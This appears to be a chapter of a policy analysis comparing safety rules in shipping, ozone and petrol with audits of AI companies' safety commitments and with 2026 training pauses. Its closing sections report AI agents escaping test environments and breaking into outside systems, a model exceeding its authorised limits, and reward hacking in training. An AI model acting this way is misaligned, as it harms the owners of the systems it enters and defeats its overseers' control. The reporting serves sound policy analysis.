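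Yip, Talley and Jin (2011), in *The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident oil spillage*, analysed accidents that the US Coast Guard had investigated between 2001 and 2008, and found that a double hull reduced the average spill by 62% for tanker ships and 20% for barges. However, double hulls can't be credited with the drop in American spills between 1991 and 1995, because the first forced retirements of single-hull ships came only in 1995. The National Academies committee attributed much of that drop to stricter inspections and to owners' fear of the larger damages they would owe under the new act.

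Congress also passed the act before the engineering questions were settled. Oil & Gas Journal's *NRC: Double Hulls Not a Sure Cure for Tanker Spills* (1991) reports that a National Research Council study of 17 designs, a year after the act, found that none was best in every accident, though the double hull was among the best values. Some owners then built double-hull ships with tanks that stretched the full width of the ship. These met every rule, but the National Academies committee calculated that they would spill about twice as much oil on average as double-hull ships with divided tanks, and some could become unstable while loading. Regulators had to write further rules to correct this.

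### The Montreal Protocol

The United States could impose its terms alone because access to its car buyers and ports was so valuable. Protecting the ozone layer required more governments to act, because chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, damage it wherever people release them.

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published a warning that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but manufacturers called the science too speculative to justify further restrictions, and European governments with large CFC producers were reluctant to act. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before anyone had proved that CFCs caused the hole.

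At first, developed countries only had to cut CFC consumption to 20% below the 1986 level by 1994 and 50% below it by 1998, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. As the evidence became more alarming, governments tightened the schedule, requiring developed countries to stop almost all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont made about a quarter. DuPont resisted new limits until 1986, then supported an international agreement. People still dispute its motives, but two likely ones are commercial. It expected regulation at home, which a treaty would extend to its foreign rivals, and it was well placed to sell the substitutes. A company that fears losing ground to competitors under premise 2 can ask for a rule that binds them all.

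Two clauses in the *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987) changed what countries stood to gain by joining. The first was a minimum participation rule, under which an agreement binds its members only once enough parties have joined. At least 11 parties, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had to ratify the treaty before it took effect. The second required members to stop trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out.

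An invented example shows what each clause does. Ten identical countries use CFCs. A country that gives them up loses 4, and every country, including that one, gains 1. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma because each is better off by 3 if it keeps using CFCs, whatever the others do, but each would gain 6 if all ten stopped.

A treaty could be written to bind nobody until seven countries have ratified it. Ratifying early would then be safe, and once six countries had ratified, the next would decide whether the treaty takes effect. That country would get 3 by joining (7 − 4) and nothing by refusing. But the remaining three countries would still rather stay out, because they would then get 7 without contributing.

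With a trade ban, each outsider might lose 0.6 for every member it can no longer trade with. Staying out of a treaty with seven members is then worth 2.8 (7 − 4.2), while joining as the eighth is worth 4 (8 − 4), so the last three countries join. The ban couldn't have started this by itself, because with only three members, another country would get 0 by joining and 1.2 by staying out. The ban turns the dilemma into an assurance game with a tipping point at five members, and the minimum participation rule gets membership past that point.

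The drafters considered ways around the ban. As later amended, the protocol covers products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and tells members to consider banning goods made using them. From 1993, a member that exported CFCs to a non-member had to count them as its own consumption. According to the Centre for Public Impact, the restrictions were meant to prevent factories from moving abroad. They exempted any non-member that could prove it was obeying the limits, so a country could avoid the penalty without joining.

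Poorer countries needed a different incentive, since rich countries had caused most of the damage. Any developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay its cuts for ten years. In 1990 the members added a fund, financed by the rich countries, to cover the agreed extra costs of complying. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol only required members to work out a procedure for handling cheating at their first meeting, and penalties came later. Being able to detect CFCs in the air protected the agreement, because inspectors did not have to enter every factory to learn that somebody was cheating. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one CFC, CFC-11, had been rising for several years when they should have been falling. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions dropped again soon afterwards.

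Every country in the United Nations has since ratified the protocol. A UN-backed scientific panel reported in 2023 that countries had phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances, and it expected the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. In October 2016 the members agreed to the Kigali Amendment, which cuts hydrofluorocarbons, the climate-warming gases that had replaced CFCs, by more than 80% over 30 years. The amendment also had a minimum participation rule, requiring 20 ratifications, and it reached that number 13 months later (IISD, 2017).

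### Leaded petrol

Lead in petrol should have been easier to phase out than CFCs. A few companies made the additive, tetraethyl lead, which General Motors and its partners began selling in 1923 to stop engines from knocking. Doctors already knew lead was poisonous, and engineers knew alcohol could also prevent knocking.

In October 1924, five workers died and dozens fell ill after making the additive for leaded petrol at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. Several cities and states banned the fuel, and the additive's makers suspended sales. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, warned that lead would poison the public so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. But the Surgeon General's committee, after a study of a few months, found no good grounds for a ban and recommended more research. Sales resumed in 1926. For the next four decades,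 companies with a financial interest in the additive paid for most of that research.

General Motors turned against leaded petrol after the Clean Air Act of 1970 forced car makers to fit catalytic converters, which lead destroys. The Environmental Protection Agency issued limits on lead in petrol in 1973, and the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, fought them in court and lost in 1976. Average blood lead among Americans fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, partly because manufacturers had also stopped using lead solder in food cans. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

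Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, 98 years after the fuel first went on sale anywhere. But some later phase-outs were fast. Governments in sub-Saharan Africa agreed in 2001 to stop using leaded petrol, and had done so by the start of 2006. By then refiners had the equipment, car makers wanted the change, and the evidence that lead harmed children's health was overwhelming.

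The comparison with CFCs suggests that having few producers can either help or hinder regulation. A few companies are easier to regulate, but they find it easier to organise against regulation, as the makers of leaded petrol did for half a century. DuPont could hope to profit from whatever replaced CFCs, whereas the Ethyl Corporation existed to sell a lead additive. The scientists who studied CFCs were also much more independent of the manufacturers than those who studied leaded petrol. No health agency in 1925 had the power to take leaded petrol off the market, even if its experts had been convinced that it was dangerous.

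### Crises and prepared laws

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that moves a neglected problem onto the political agenda. The poisoned syrup, the thalidomide births and the *Exxon Valdez* spill were all focusing events. A shocking accident would not necessarily be enough to bring about AI safeguards, since the refinery deaths of 1924 also shocked the public but did not lead to a lasting ban on leaded gasoline.

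The political scientist John Kingdon offered the most widely used explanation in 1984. He thought that attention to a problem, the development of solutions and the political will to act proceed separately, and that a major law can pass only if they meet during a short "window of opportunity". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most windows close unused, and stress that the solution often has to exist before the crisis because politicians may turn to something else before anyone can design one.

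This matches the history of the drug laws, where Congress amended bills its members had argued over for years. *Coastal Oil Pollution* (Kurtz, 2004) describes a similar pattern in tanker regulation. Measures against coastal spills had stalled for decades in congressional subcommittees friendly to the industry, and the *Exxon Valdez* spill alone does not explain why they became law. For ozone, governments had signed a general treaty on research and cooperation in March 1985, two months before the Antarctic ozone hole became public, so negotiators already had a forum.

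A larger disaster can lead to less change than a smaller one. In 2010, BP's Deepwater Horizon well caused the worst oil spill in American history. SEJ's *Historic Oil Spill Fails To Produce Gains For U.S. Environmentalists* relays a 2010 report that neither the spill nor the worst coal-mining accident in 40 years had brought environmentalists the kind of victory that earlier disasters had.

Kingdon's theory is easier to apply after an event than before it. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2018) complains that its metaphor of streams and windows is so flexible that most scholars use it superficially and struggle to apply it systematically. If a law fails, for example, one can always decide later that the political will was missing. The theory's practical advice is still sound: somebody who wants a law passed after the next crisis should finish the draft before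 the crisis happens.

### How fast the industries changed

| Case | Safeguard available | Main rule | Near-full adoption | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts in cars | 1949 | 1966 act, in force for belts by 1968 | New cars in 1968; 86% of people wearing them by about 2012 | Nader's book |
| Airbags | Mid-1970s | 1984 and 1991 | New cars by the 1998 model year | Court ruling, no single disaster |
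| Safety tests for drugs | Before 1937 | 1938 | New drugs at once | Poisoned syrup |
| Proof that drugs work | Late 1940s | 1962 | New drugs at once; older ones largely by 1984 | Thalidomide |
| Double-hull tankers | 1970s | 1990 in the US, 1992 internationally | 2015 in US waters | *Exxon Valdez* |
| Replacing CFCs | 1970s for sprays, about 1990 for refrigerators | 1987 | 1996 in rich countries, 2010 elsewhere | Antarctic ozone hole |
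| Unleaded petrol | 1920s | 1973 in the US | 1996 in the US, 2021 worldwide | Catalytic converters, then health evidence |

Premise 4 is false if it means that whole industries can't change quickly. After a crisis, American legislators took three to eighteen months to act, and manufacturers of new products often complied within a few years. But the safeguard had usually gone unused for a decade or more before the crisis. This is little comfort to anyone who needs protection before the first disaster, though governments sometimes act on a serious warning before they have proof, as they did with the Montreal Protocol.

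The quicker changes had most of these conditions in common:

- **Few firms had to change.** Car makers fitted belts long before drivers wore them. The makers of leaded petrol show that this condition is not enough.
- **A workable substitute existed or was close, at a tolerable price.** Industry forecasts of the price were sometimes too high, as with double hulls.
- **The public could see the harm and trace it to a product.** Lead poisoning was widespread but hard to see, and its victims had no reason to blame petrol.
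- **Outsiders could check compliance cheaply.** A buyer can see a seat belt, a port inspector can see a second hull, and laboratories can measure CFCs in the air.
- **Outsiders needed something the rule-makers controlled.** Ships that broke the American rules lost access to American ports, and countries that rejected the Montreal Protocol lost trade.
- **A proposal was ready, and somebody had the power to adopt it.** The Surgeon General had neither in 1925.

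Most of the cases on this list are famous for having succeeded, which is a reason to treat it with some caution. Many other safeguards may have had cheap substitutes, visible victims and a bill in committee, and still not have been adopted. Few people write histories of laws that did not pass, so nobody can tell from these cases how often the conditions lead to change.

Comparisons within an industry are more trustworthy because more of the conditions stay the same. Seat belts and airbags had the same manufacturers and regulator, but manufacturers put belts in every new car about two years after the 1966 act, while airbags took almost thirty years from the first proposal. The main differences were that airbags cost more, the industry opposed them harder, and no scandal on the scale of the one in 1966 weakened its resistance.

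## Audits of AI companies' safety commitments

Outsiders can't easily see how carefully an AI company tests its models, so researchers who check companies' safety promises have mostly relied on what the companies choose to publish. The researchers' scores are still some of the best evidence on how well companies keep voluntary commitments when nobody enforces them.

### The White House commitments

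In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, share information about risks with governments and one another, reward outsiders who report flaws, and protect their model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to copy it). They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, research the risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change. The White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept these commitments.

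Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, keeping to the original wording. The commitment on weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for each of the 16 companies. They counted only what the company had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. If they found no adequate document, the company scored zero on that question.

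The companies scored 52% on average (53% in the first version of the paper). OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple, which had signed the commitments only five months before the cutoff, scored 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 hardly develop models of their own, so the commitment barely applied to them.

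Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could honour the other seven privately and get no credit, and it may have good reason to stay silent, since a detailed account of how it guards its model weights could help somebody steal them. Wang and colleagues accept this but still count silence as failure, because the companies made their promises in public and have spoken in favour of transparency. They add that at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three questions about weights, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves.

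The 52% is therefore the share of promises for which companies published evidence, and they may have kept more. Asking the companies directly seems to produce similar results, though. A year after the first promises, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the original seven companies what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she too found more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information and rewarding outside reports.

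Elsewhere the scoring was generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The average score for marking AI-generated content was 92%, but half the companies made no images or audio, and most of these got full credit because they had no such content to mark.

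Premise 1, that a safeguard burdens whoever adopts it while others get most of the benefit, explains some of the differences between commitments. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. But the eight companies that made images or audio averaged 84% on marking AI-generated content, even though this mostly benefits people outside the company. Many of the eight followed an industry standard, and six sat on its steering committee. A shared standard may have made this commitment easier to keep, because each company knew what the others were doing.

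The study can't show how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour, because it has no measurement from before July 2023 and no comparison with companies that didn't sign. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the gap arose because the early signatories already worked in ways that fitted the commitments. Economists studying Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, had the same problem, but they could correct for it using a federal record of every large plant's emissions. AI has no equivalent record. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, saying what they did about it and what they would have done anyway.

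### The Seoul commitments

A more demanding set of promises followed in May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, before the next summit in France in early 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields, the framework had to set out the level at which a risk becomes "intolerable". The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level.

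This is a promise to stop, which premise 2 suggests a company can't realistically keep unless its rivals stop too. It sets no penalty for breaking the promise, and each company decides for itself what is intolerable.

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had missed the deadline by about ten months. At least Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no full framework in mid-2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) advised them to publish one.

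Sixty percent of the signatories, including most of the best-known American developers, had published a framework, which was the easiest of their commitments to meet. Two of China's leading developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had neither signed the agreement nor published a framework.

### Reading the frameworks

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scored the commitments in each of the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). SaferAI had adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 50% for a moderately detailed commitment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Commitments worded as "we may" scored lower than those worded as "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring and two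 others checked it for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. SaferAI chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach and scored only the text of each framework, so 34% doesn't mean that Anthropic is a third of the way to being safe. A careless company could score higher than a careful one by promising more in writing. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

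A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Each of those commitments is evidently possible, since some developer has already made it. The gap is widest on governance, where copying the best commitments would give a score of 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Most of the frameworks don't mention a senior executive in charge of risk, and seven of the 12 don't mention internal audit.

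AI companies may be reluctant to appoint a risk officer because that person could delay a release. Expense alone is a poor explanation, since the appointment costs little compared with training a model.

The frameworks are also weak at finding new dangers. Nearly all list a few known dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but no company scored above 10% on having a process to discover others. For the risk that people lose control of an AI system, companies mostly describe research they intend to do.

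### Promises too vague to break

The Seoul commitments depend on companies defining intolerable risk, which is one of the weakest areas of their frameworks. All 12 frameworks scored below 25% on it. Many use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no stated way to measure them.

SaferAI prefers commitments with two measurable parts. For example, a company might promise that if its model helps amateurs complete half the steps of a cyberattack, it won't release the model until its filters block 99% of such requests. An outsider who saw the test results could tell whether the company had kept its promise. If the company promises only to apply "appropriate" safeguards to "severe" risks, its executives and critics can look at the same results and sincerely disagree about whether it broke the promise.

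The White House study gives a rough idea of how much disagreement vague wording allows. The two researchers who scored the companies disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, almost a quarter, before they discussed them with their colleagues. They attributed much of this to ambiguous wording in the commitments, though some came from differences in how much detail companies published. Neither researcher was defending a company, whereas a company accused of a breach would have a much stronger motive to find another interpretation.

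Outsiders can more easily tell when a company breaks a precise promise, as xAI's experience suggests. The company's draft framework set specific limits on capabilities. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's limits on cyberattack tests. The final framework, published in August, left those limits out. xAI had also promised to share its test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Outsiders could identify both problems only because xAI had at some point put specific limits and a specific promise in writing.

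Some frameworks also let companies judge a model's risk against what competitors have already released. Suppose each company may release a model up to 5% riskier than the riskiest one on the market. After ten releases at that limit, the accepted risk would have risen by more than 60% without any company breaking its promise. Such a clause makes some sense in an assurance game, where a company benefits from being safe only if its rival is safe too. But the clause would need to tighten standards when rivals become safer, as well as loosen them when rivals take more risk, and companies would need a way to verify what their rivals are doing.

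Vague commitments also weaken later penalties, because the expected penalty depends on the chance of proving a breach. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fine may even encourage vagueness, since companies can lower their risk of a violation by promising less.

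Frequent revisions make it even harder to hold a company to its commitments. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Developers should update their policies as they learn more about their models. But when companies don't explain each change, as SaferAI complains, outsiders struggle to tell whether it improves or weakens the policy.

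### Scores from campaigners

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, publishes the best-known ratings. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3 and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in up to six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Each expert decided how to weight the 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

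The table sets these grades beside the results of the two other studies for the companies that appear in at least two of them.

| Company | White House promises, to end of 2024 | Safety framework | Overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
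| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead every column no matter who did the scoring, but the absolute scores depend on the scorer's standard. Microsoft gets 73% when measured against a three-page promise and 18% when measured against the practice of the nuclear industry. The institute's grades for safety frameworks aren't fully independent of SaferAI's scores, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence.

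Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the panel's experts include prominent researchers who are publicly worried about advanced AI. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it would be safe, which measures agreement with a policy more than safe conduct. Mistral, which got the lowest score, told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own controls.

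These objections apply more to the grades than to the institute's main factual finding, which readers can check against published policies. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached certain danger levels. Anthropic did so when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Some of the new policies make a pause depend on what competitors do.

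The Future of Life Institute also looked at whether employees can safely report broken promises, which matters because employees can see things that outsiders can't. It rated the companies' whistleblowing policies out of 10, giving Anthropic, Google and OpenAI between 5 and 6, Meta 4.7, and the other five 1 or less. A low score can mean just that a company published nothing. None of the nine showed that it measures whether its reporting system works.

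The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit that also campaigns on AI companies' conduct, records changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them on its Watchtower website. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* concludes that when a commitment conflicts with releasing a model, the release tends to take priority. The site helps identify such cases, but it can't show how often they occur, because a promise that a company keeps doesn't produce an entry. The group has also credited companies with progress. Its review of the Seoul promises found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic specifically addressed serious dangers such as biological weapons and models that deceive their developers, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

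### What spread after 2023

These audits mostly compare companies with what they promised or with an ideal. Companies look better when compared with early 2023. No developer had a frontier safety framework until September 2023, and 12 had one by the end of 2025. Outside testing also grew. METR's *Featured Research* includes one evaluation from 2023, three from 2024 and nine from 2025. Six of the nine from 2025 were done in partnership with the developer.

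Some outside checks now involve much more than reviewing documents. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. This is much closer to the nuclear industry's inspections than to the chemical industry's audits. But METR worked with Anthropic's consent and has no power to delay a release.

It is hard to say how much of this growth the commitments caused. All 12 frameworks on METR's list came from companies that signed the Seoul commitments, at the summit or later, but companies that already planned to publish a framework were the most likely to sign. Developers also had other reasons to test more, because models became more capable over the same years and legislators began to threaten regulation.

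The companies' promises probably mattered most as drafts for later rules. California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both require developers to have safety frameworks, an idea that companies and METR had been trying out since 2023. Congress could act quickly on medicines in 1962 because it had a bill ready, and the frameworks gave AI legislators something similar to work from. On this view, a weak voluntary framework is still worth having if a legislature later makes it compulsory, though the legislature may also copy its vague wording.

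The safeguards that spread without a penalty were mainly documents, tests and reports, which a company can often fit around its release schedule. The promise to stop at a danger level could prevent a release, and the four leading American developers have weakened it. Premise 2 predicts this pattern, but it could also have arisen because the companies decided that their original danger levels were badly chosen.

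## What AI companies did under pressure in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause work on any model it couldn't make acceptably safe. By the end of August, Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their training for safety reasons. Premise 2, that a developer acting alone loses ground to its rivals, predicts the withdrawal but not the pauses. How much the pauses count against the premise depends on what the companies stopped, for how long, and what their rivals did in the meantime.

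### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy was mainly a set of if-then promises. If a model became capable enough to help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards, or pause if it couldn't do so in time. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund compare the earlier terms with those that took effect on February 24, 2026.

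| Subject | Earlier policy | Policy from February 24, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic pauses development and release | No general promise to pause |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Protecting model weights from state-backed thieves | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
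| Safeguards for future models | Set two capability levels ahead | Set one level ahead, plus public goals that are not "hard commitments" |
| Reports | One for each model | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is very close to premise 2. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation had not yet arisen. It gave up the promise because it expected rivals to put it in that position.

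In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons that would apply even to a developer with no competitors. First, Anthropic often can't tell from its tests whether a model has crossed a danger level. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer easily argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Second, a single company may be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. Anthropic cites RAND, a policy research institute, which considers security against the most capable state hackers impossible at present.

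The announcement also contains some evidence against a strong version of premise 2. Anthropic had introduced its current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on its own, at what it considered a reasonable cost, and some other developers then built similar filters. Companies can apparently adopt safeguards despite competition if the cost is low enough.

The old promise was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer without equivalent protection had reached a danger level or was about to. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They also argue that the promise gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt.

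They still see a loss, because a pause would have shown governments that a leading developer took the danger seriously, whereas a company that reports an unacceptable risk and releases the model anyway will attract much less attention. Other companies may also use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but he prefers an open withdrawal to a silent breach later.

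Anthropic retained two conditional promises to delay, and both depend on its competitors. If it develops an extremely capable model and has clear evidence that nobody else will do so soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with a model that capable can already make such a case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

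Anthropic's promise about a lead follows the logic of *Racing to the Precipice*, in which the leading team can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. Anthropic also promises to match careful competitors, as a player in an assurance game would. Neither promise covers a close rival with weak safeguards, which is the case Anthropic says it fears. Anthropic also admits that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in. It kept its appendix on competitors in the version of the policy that took effect on July 8.

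### The July break-in and the pauses

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

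Anthropic had incidents too. On July 30, it reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times during testing. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

Most of the pauses that followed affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. An agent in training may be able to run code or use the internet, so it can do damage before its release.

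| Company | What it held back | Length | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Over by August 18 |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | Over |
| OpenAI | Some smaller experimental runs | Not stated | Still on hold on September 1 |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Not stated | Over by August 31 |
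| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks | Mostly over by August 31 |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, to October 1 | Over |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | No new date in reports of the October restart |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pauses to the July break-in and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced on August 7 that it was slowing work on Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have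 been the first time a frontier developer slowed one of its own models because of cyber risk.

This counts in favour of voluntary safety frameworks, because OpenAI had written down a danger level, concluded that a model might have reached it, and tightened its controls, though no law aimed at that danger level required it to. But OpenAI also decided for itself when the controls were good enough. On September 1, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into forbidden hacking work, compared with 59% for an earlier model. Other filters should catch some of the rest, and OpenAI limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

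Later in September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again and had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before resuming training on October 1. The pause lasted 11 days, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

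OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but shelved it after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal). OpenAI could still sell the previous Astra, so it gave up only the extra revenue that a better model would have brought, even though keeping a product from customers looks like the year's most expensive decision.

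### What rivals did meanwhile

The August pauses were not a good test of premise 2, because they were short and the two leading developers were both holding back training at about the same time. A good test would require one developer to stop for a long time while equally capable rivals carried on. When Anthropic disclosed its pauses, Nolan (2026) described it as the second of the leading developers to reveal one, after OpenAI.

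OpenAI's 11-day pause in September is a slightly better test. Competitors kept bringing out products during it. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), and Google announced its new frontier model (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). This doesn't show that either company took advantage of the pause, since both must have trained their models earlier.

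A pause in training also does less commercial damage than it may seem to, because it delays future models while the company keeps selling its current ones. OpenAI described the new security work as causing "great cost and delays" to its research but did not quantify either.

OpenAI estimates that the new automated systems monitoring its agents use about 20% as much computing power as the work they monitor. A rival that skips the monitoring can spend that computing power on a better model. A company may find it easier to stop for two weeks after an embarrassing break-in than to keep up this monitoring for years when nothing has gone wrong.

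### Why they stopped

Conscience, fear of liability, concern for reputation, and the threat of regulation could each explain the pauses. Any of these motives would have led a company to do much the same thing in August, so outsiders can't tell them apart with confidence.

The best evidence that an AI company acted out of conscience comes from before the July incidents. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on one of its models after noticing signs of reward hacking, which means finding ways to earn rewards without doing the task properly. In April, it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them, and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. Publicity is an unlikely motive, because Anthropic published its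 account of these measures, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), only on August 31. Commercial self-interest is more likely, because a model that cheats at its tasks is a worse product, and a thief who copied the weights would take Anthropic's most valuable property.

Liability is easier to assign for the July break-in than for most of the harms people fear from AI. The victim can be identified, and the harm is much easier than usual to trace to one developer because the company's own agents broke in. Lawsuits and official investigations followed.

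Reputation matters to both companies because they sell agents to businesses, which must give those agents access to their computer systems. Anthropic had another reason to look trustworthy, since it was preparing to go public.

The threat of regulation is harder to judge. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House early in August to discuss how the government would regulate frontier models. OpenAI announced its slowdown of Astra three days after the meeting, and a White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration. Because there were so few frontier developers, each could expect its own conduct to affect what the government did. However, the administration had shown little interest in strict rules, so state legislatures were probably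 the more credible threat.

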